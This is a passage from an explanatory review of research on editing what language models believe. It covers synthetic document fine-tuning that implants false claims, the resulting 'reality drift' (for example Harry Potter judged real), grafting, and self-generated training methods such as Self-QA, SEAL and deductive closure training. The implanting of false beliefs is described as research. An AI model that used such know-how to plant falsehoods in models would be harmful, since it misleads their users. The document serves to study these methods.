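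To get round this, the researchers used a tool that shows which words the model's internal states make more likely. When the prompt contained a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" turned up often in the original model but almost disappeared in the trained one. This is some evidence that the trained model no longer treated the claim as false. However, these words also became much rarer for false statements in the prompt without the special markers, so the training may have partly dulled the model's reaction to falsehood in general.

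### Harry Potter becomes more real

SDF can damage more than the belief it targets, as Dennett suspected surgery on Tom would. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that it can make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones, including things that the training documents never mention. They call this reality drift.

The experiments compared the probabilities that models gave to "real" and "fictional" when asked about a person, company or substance. The clearest results came from models trained on documents about invented AI behaviour and invented companies. This training raised the probability Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real from 1 to 55 per cent. For the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, the probability rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Training on thousands of confident reports about companies that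 don't exist seems to have made the model more likely to classify other fictional entities as real.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the documents. Sutradhar and Roger used the same question with Qwen3-8B models that had each learned one ordinary false claim. The average probability they gave famous fictional things rose only from 0.2 to 6 per cent, but for newly invented names, such as a mineral called orrenite, it rose from under 1 to 34 per cent. Their model that took claims from the prompt gave those names only 12 per cent. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that unrelated beliefs used for comparison stayed largely stable in a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

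The marker at the top of each document reduces the drift. In the Qwen3-14B models, it cut the average probability for fictional things from about 52 to 26 per cent. But it also weakened the behaviour that the documents were supposed to teach.

Nutter and colleagues suspect that much of the trouble comes from when SDF is applied. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Researchers usually apply SDF after both stages, which may disturb what the model learned in the second. When the team instead trained a model on the documents before a short second stage of their own, it believed the documents' invented claims, but its belief in other invented claims rose by only about 5 percentage points.

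Repeating the second stage for every new claim would be slow and expensive, so they proposed a shortcut called grafting. They apply SDF to a copy of the model from before the second stage, record how much each weight changes, and add the same changes to the finished model. They tried this on Qwen3-14B with five false claims. The scores run from 0 to 100, and decisiveness is how strongly the model prefers one thing to another across many pairs, with 0 meaning that it might as well toss a coin:

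| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Telling real from made-up things | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SDF | 10 | 79 | 87 | 65 |
| SDF on the finished model | 93 | 64 | 67 | 31 |
| Grafting | 82 | 78 | 81 | 60 |

Grafting implanted the claims a little less firmly than ordinary SDF, so Nutter and colleagues tested whether this explained why it did less harm. They took an earlier version of the ordinary SDF model that believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted one. That version still scored only 66 on general ability and 33 on decisiveness, so most of the damage had come before the belief had fully formed.

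## Having a language model work out what new information implies

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers describe in advance what the world would be like if a claim were true. A language model can often work this out itself when the claim is in its prompt. If Ruth pastes in the new timetable and mentions her concert, the model can tell her that she will have to miss the encore. Several teams have tried to carry this reasoning over into a model's weights by having the model write down what follows from some new information and then training it on what it wrote.

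### Reading the news and remembering it

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 short news items, most of them invented, and five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. The items cover mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and world events. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and one of its questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 equals (28).

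The experiments used six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. When the news item was in the prompt, the models with at least 3 billion weights did well. The two smaller models struggled even then, so they had trouble reasoning about the news as well as remembering it.

The researchers then tried plain fine-tuning. They trained each model to repeat the news item when a user asked about its subject, and tested it without the item in the prompt. Even the larger models did badly. One item announced that Git, a program for tracking changes to code, could now use AI to merge conflicting versions. After training on it, the largest model still answered that Git had no such feature.

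Park and colleagues tried three remedies. In each, the model had the news item in its prompt while it wrote the training material:

- For paraphrases, it restated the item again and again in different words.
- For implications, it wrote paragraphs about what the item would lead to.
- For Self-QA, it wrote a series of questions about the item, then answered them in a separate conversation.

The researchers produced 1,024 short training conversations per item in this way and left the original item out of the prompts. The model had written its text with access to the news, so it had to learn to produce the same text without it.

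One item reports that Harvard astronomers have found a brown dwarf, Renovatio Proxima, 4.21 light years away, which would make it closer than Proxima Centauri, at 4.25 light years. A model wrote questions about the item, including how far away Renovatio Proxima is and what its discovery implies about earlier astronomy. With the item in its prompt, the model answered that the distance is 4.21 light years and that astronomers had been wrong about which star is nearest. In training, it had to predict these answers from the questions alone, so the distance had to come from its weights.

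Another item shows how this can change a model's answers. In it, Burj Al-Aali, a 1,200-metre tower in Saudi Arabia, is now the world's tallest building. A test question asks whether a new 1,000-metre skyscraper would take the record. It would if the 828-metre Burj Khalifa were still the tallest. After Self-QA training, the model with 14 billion weights answered that it wouldn't, because Burj Al-Aali is taller.

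The model had not learned the item perfectly. It described the tower as still under construction, and it wrote that "the news mentions" the tower, though its prompt contained no news. It may have learned this phrase in training, because the training answers it had generated itself often referred to the news, despite instructions to answer as if it already knew the information.

### Why self-made questions helped most

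Self-QA did best overall. In the larger models, it worked almost as well for mathematics and programming as putting the news in the prompt, but clearly less well for discoveries, records and world events. Implications helped less, and paraphrases did little for the 14-billion-weight model.

Park and colleagues didn't isolate the reason, but practice seems likely. A paraphrase of the addiplication item only repeats the formula, while a question about the addiplication of 2 and 5 makes the model apply it to get 35. The test requires the same skill with different numbers. The format may also have helped. Implication training taught models to respond to requests such as "Tell me more about" a subject, while Self-QA taught them to answer questions, as the test required.

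World events have consequences that are harder to anticipate. In one item, Puerto Rico has become the 51st American state, and the test question is which states have two-word names, excluding those with "New", "North", "South" or "West". The answer is now Rhode Island and Puerto Rico. A model might write hundreds of questions about Puerto Rico without including that one.

A model's existing beliefs can also get in the way. Another item reports that Donald Trump launched a meme coin, a type of cryptocurrency. After training on implications of this news, a model with 7 billion weights wrote that no president was known to have launched one. It then chose the answer that meme coins had existed since the 1960s, even though it had just called that answer incorrect.

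The test has some weaknesses. A model could answer some questions without the news, for instance by reasoning that the break-up of the European Union would have surprised most people. The researchers also reported each model's score from the point in training where it did best on the test questions, which inflates the results for every method. The main findings held when they used the final scores instead, except that plain fine-tuning almost always fell to zero.

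The material that the models wrote for themselves also contained mistakes. One answer about supersonic flights claimed that they could strain local water supplies, though nothing in the news item suggested this. Another answer, about Canada winning the World Cup, turned into a list of facts about the Canadian flag and currency. The researchers also trained each of the six models on questions and answers written by each of the others. A model learned the news well only when both it and the model that wrote the material were capable, though strong models trained on a weaker model's material could still outperform the model that wrote it.

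Putting the news item in front of each question and answer during training removed almost all the benefit. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. Training changes the weights most when the model assigns the next word a low probability. If the distance to Renovatio Proxima, 4.21 light years, already appears earlier in the text, the model can easily predict the number when it comes up again, so it learns little from it. A textbook that defines a term on one page and uses it on the next could cause the same problem.

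In most runs, training a model on the news also made it worse at using the same news in its prompt, though the ability often returned with further training.

### Spreading a truth and finding an error

Park and colleagues had the models assume that Renovatio Proxima exists and work out what else would then be true. The models didn't have to judge whether it exists. The implications they worked out are the ripple effects that direct edits to a model's weights usually miss.

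Finding out which belief is false is a different task from working out what new information implies. Suppose a model's weights make it answer that Ruth's train leaves at 11.40. If someone supplies the new time, the model can work out that she will miss the encore. Otherwise, it has to discover that this belief, among the millions it may have, needs correcting. Being good at drawing consequences doesn't help much with this, because a model that worked out everything that follows from 11.40 would only add false beliefs that agreed with one another.

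Other designs give the model different amounts of help with finding the error.

### Rewarding a model for useful notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare a model trained with their method, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of implications. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set, then test each copy with questions about the passage without showing it the text. They train the original model to write more like the set that produced the best score, so it learns by trial and error what kind of notes it learns best from.

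The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test, and two rounds of this training with 50 passages each. The table gives the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without seeing the passage, after learning one passage at a time or 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
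| The passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing, as with plain fine-tuning on the news items. Learning to write better notes raised its score by about 7 points for single passages. Its own notes then helped it at least as much as notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

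SEAL uses an answer key to choose which notes to reward. The key tests whether the model has learned the content of the passage, not whether that content is true. If both the passage and the key gave 11.40 for Ruth's train, SEAL would reward the notes that best taught the old time. Needing a key also limits where researchers can use the method, because most texts don't come with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its prompt. That would remove the need for a key, but the model would still be tested against the passage, even if the passage was wrong.

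SEAL also causes forgetting. When the researchers updated a model's weights after each of a series of passages, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. The reward depended only on the latest passage, so it did not encourage preserving old knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising notes that damage earlier learning, or restricting the weight changes to directions that don't affect old facts, as AlphaEdit does.

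Other methods aim to reduce forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a model with a demonstration in its prompt serves as the teacher for the same model without the demonstration. This reportedly teaches new skills and facts better than ordinary fine-tuning while preserving earlier abilities. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Tuning* that their self-teaching method also preserves previous knowledge well. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own instructions for turning a passage into training text. All of these concern how a model learns from material that somebody has given it.

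### Keeping the most probable consistent set

Deductive closure training can work without outside material. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) start with a claim from either a trusted source or the model itself. The model writes further claims that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program then looks for the most probable way to label all the claims true or false consistently, so that if the starting claim is true, any claim that follows from it is also true and any claim that contradicts it is false. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the claims labelled true.

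Suppose a model starts with the false claim that country music began in the United Kingdom. The model writes that country music began in Europe, which follows from the claim, and that country music began in the United States, which contradicts the claim. The table gives invented probabilities for two models, one that leans towards an American origin and one that leans towards a European origin.

| Claim | Model that leans towards America | Model that leans towards Europe |
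|---|---|---|
| Country music began in the UK | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It began in Europe | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| It began in the US | 0.9 | 0.2 |

For the model that leans towards America, the only consistent labelling that keeps the British claim scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. The best labelling that rejects it scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore rejects the British claim and keeps the American one, even though the model gave the British claim a 0.6 probability of being true.

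For the model that leans towards Europe, keeping the British claim scores 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, and the best alternative scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The model therefore keeps the false British claim, adds a second falsehood about Europe, and trains on both. The procedure corrects isolated mistakes but reinforces mistakes that the model's other beliefs support. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the procedure may perpetuate false claims in some subjects without their tests detecting the problem.

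The researchers also tried the method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without giving it any outside facts. The share of claims about people, places and things that the model correctly judged true or false rose from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent. Without the consistency step, it rose only to 77.5 per cent. They also tested the model on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model called both claims true in 34 per cent of pairs before training and 19 per cent afterwards. After training, it still judged both claims correctly in only about half of the pairs.

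Akyürek and colleagues explain that a model can become more accurate without learning anything from outside because some of its errors come from failing to connect facts it has already learned. They prove that, under certain conditions, a simplified version of the method, without the consistency step, can't make the right answer to a question less likely. If the starting claims are right with a probability of at least p, the proof requires that seeing a correct related claim raise the average probability of the right answer to at least its old value divided by p. For example, if that answer had a probability of 0.5 and p is 0.8, the related claims must raise it to at least 0.625. If p is only 0.4, they would have to raise it to 1.25, which is impossible, so the proof offers no guarantee for a subject on which the model is usually wrong.

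When the starting claim comes from a trusted source, the researchers fix its label as true, and the method only has to work out what the claim implies. They tested this with questions that combine a new fact with older ones. For example, a model that learns Britain has a new prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister's wife is. After ten new facts, a version of the method that trained the model on two kinds of implication answered 30 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 11 per cent for MEMIT and under 1 per cent for plain fine-tuning. After 1,000 facts, that version answered 15 per cent correctly, compared with 0.6 per cent for MEMIT and 4 per cent for plain fine-tuning.

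Deductive closure training also helped models answer reversed questions. Models that had learned the name of a celebrity's mother or father could name that parent's child 2 per cent of the time after plain fine-tuning and 48 per cent of the time after deductive closure training.

Some of the implications didn't follow. Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 of the implications and contradictions generated for the true-or-false test and found 74 valid. When the model checked its own work, the valid share rose to 82 per cent, but the model threw out about two-thirds of the claims, including many valid ones. On the questions about new facts, only about a third of the implications followed strictly, though most were plausible. Given the invented fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model concluded that he was born in Finland.

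A truth maintenance system would have recorded where that conclusion came from and withdrawn it if someone withdrew the claim about pesäpallo. Fine-tuning keeps no such record, so if the starting claim turns out to be wrong, someone also has to find and correct the conclusions drawn from it in the weights.

### Asking for the belief behind a wrong answer

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, start from a model's mistakes. Asked which animal has the best camouflage in the Sahara, a koala, a horned viper, a gyrfalcon or a sloth, OLMo chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird. The researchers then had the model write a statement linking the question to its wrong answer. It wrote that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sandy terrain.

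To find such a fact, b, they search for text with a high value of

P(b | question) × P(wrong answer | question, b)

The first factor measures how naturally the fact follows the question for the model, and the second measures how strongly the fact leads to the wrong answer. "A desert contains very little food" might score well on the first but poorly on the second, because it gives no reason to choose a gyrfalcon. The researchers use the same search to find a fact that leads to the right answer. They then reverse the usual training on the wrong answer and its supporting fact, a form of unlearning that makes both less probable, and train normally on the right answer and its supporting fact.

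They tried this on three models with about 7 billion weights each and three sets of questions. On questions outside the training set, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points. The paper also gives a gain of up to 9.6 points, but that is relative to a method that suppressed only the wrong answers and made the model worse. Suppressing wrong answers seems to have helped with new questions only when they also suppressed a stated reason for each answer.

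The method also turned some right answers into wrong ones. In the question set that included the gyrfalcon, OLMo originally got about 920 of every 1,000 training questions right and 80 wrong. Afterwards, it answered about 75 of those 80 correctly but got about 49 of the 920 wrong. Across all the models and question sets, between 4 and 11 per cent of the answers that had been right became wrong.

This method comes closer to finding a false belief than the others, because nobody has to tell the model that gyrfalcons don't live in deserts. But the model is given an answer key that identifies its wrong answers and supplies the right ones, so it only has to propose a reason for the mistake.

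The reason a model proposes may not be the one behind its original answer. The prompt supplies the wrong answer and asks for a fact that would support it, so the model could make one up, as Dennett's patient made up details about his brother. Niwa and colleagues found that only 20 to 32 per cent of the wording in these statements matched the models' original training text, and concluded that the models had formed the beliefs themselves. But the overlap could also be this low if the models had invented the statements on the spot. The researchers did not check whether people found the statements reasonable, and list this as future work.

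A wrong answer also doesn't show that the reason given for it is false. A model might know that gyrfalcons are good at hiding and answer wrongly only because it overlooks where they live. If it gave that fact as its reason, the method would suppress a true belief. The black swan raised the same difficulty, since it showed that at least one of four sentences was false but not which one. Someone could check each stated fact before suppressing it, but they would then need a source of information about gyrfalcons as well as an answer key.

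### Looking something up first

A mistaken belief about Ruth's train could survive all these methods. It might fit everything else the model had learned about trains, so a search for contradictions would not find it. Checking against an answer key would reveal it only if someone knew the new time and had included a question about the last train.

A model that could browse the web might find the new timetable itself. Zweiger and colleagues imagine a system that acts over a long period and, after each interaction, writes itself training text about what it has learned. If it looked up the timetable, it could then update its weights with the new time and the consequences for anyone staying for an encore. It would still need a reason to check that train rather than thousands of others, and a way to tell the railway's page from an out-of-date copy. If it trained on the wrong page, it would learn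 the wrong time and the consequences that follow from it.
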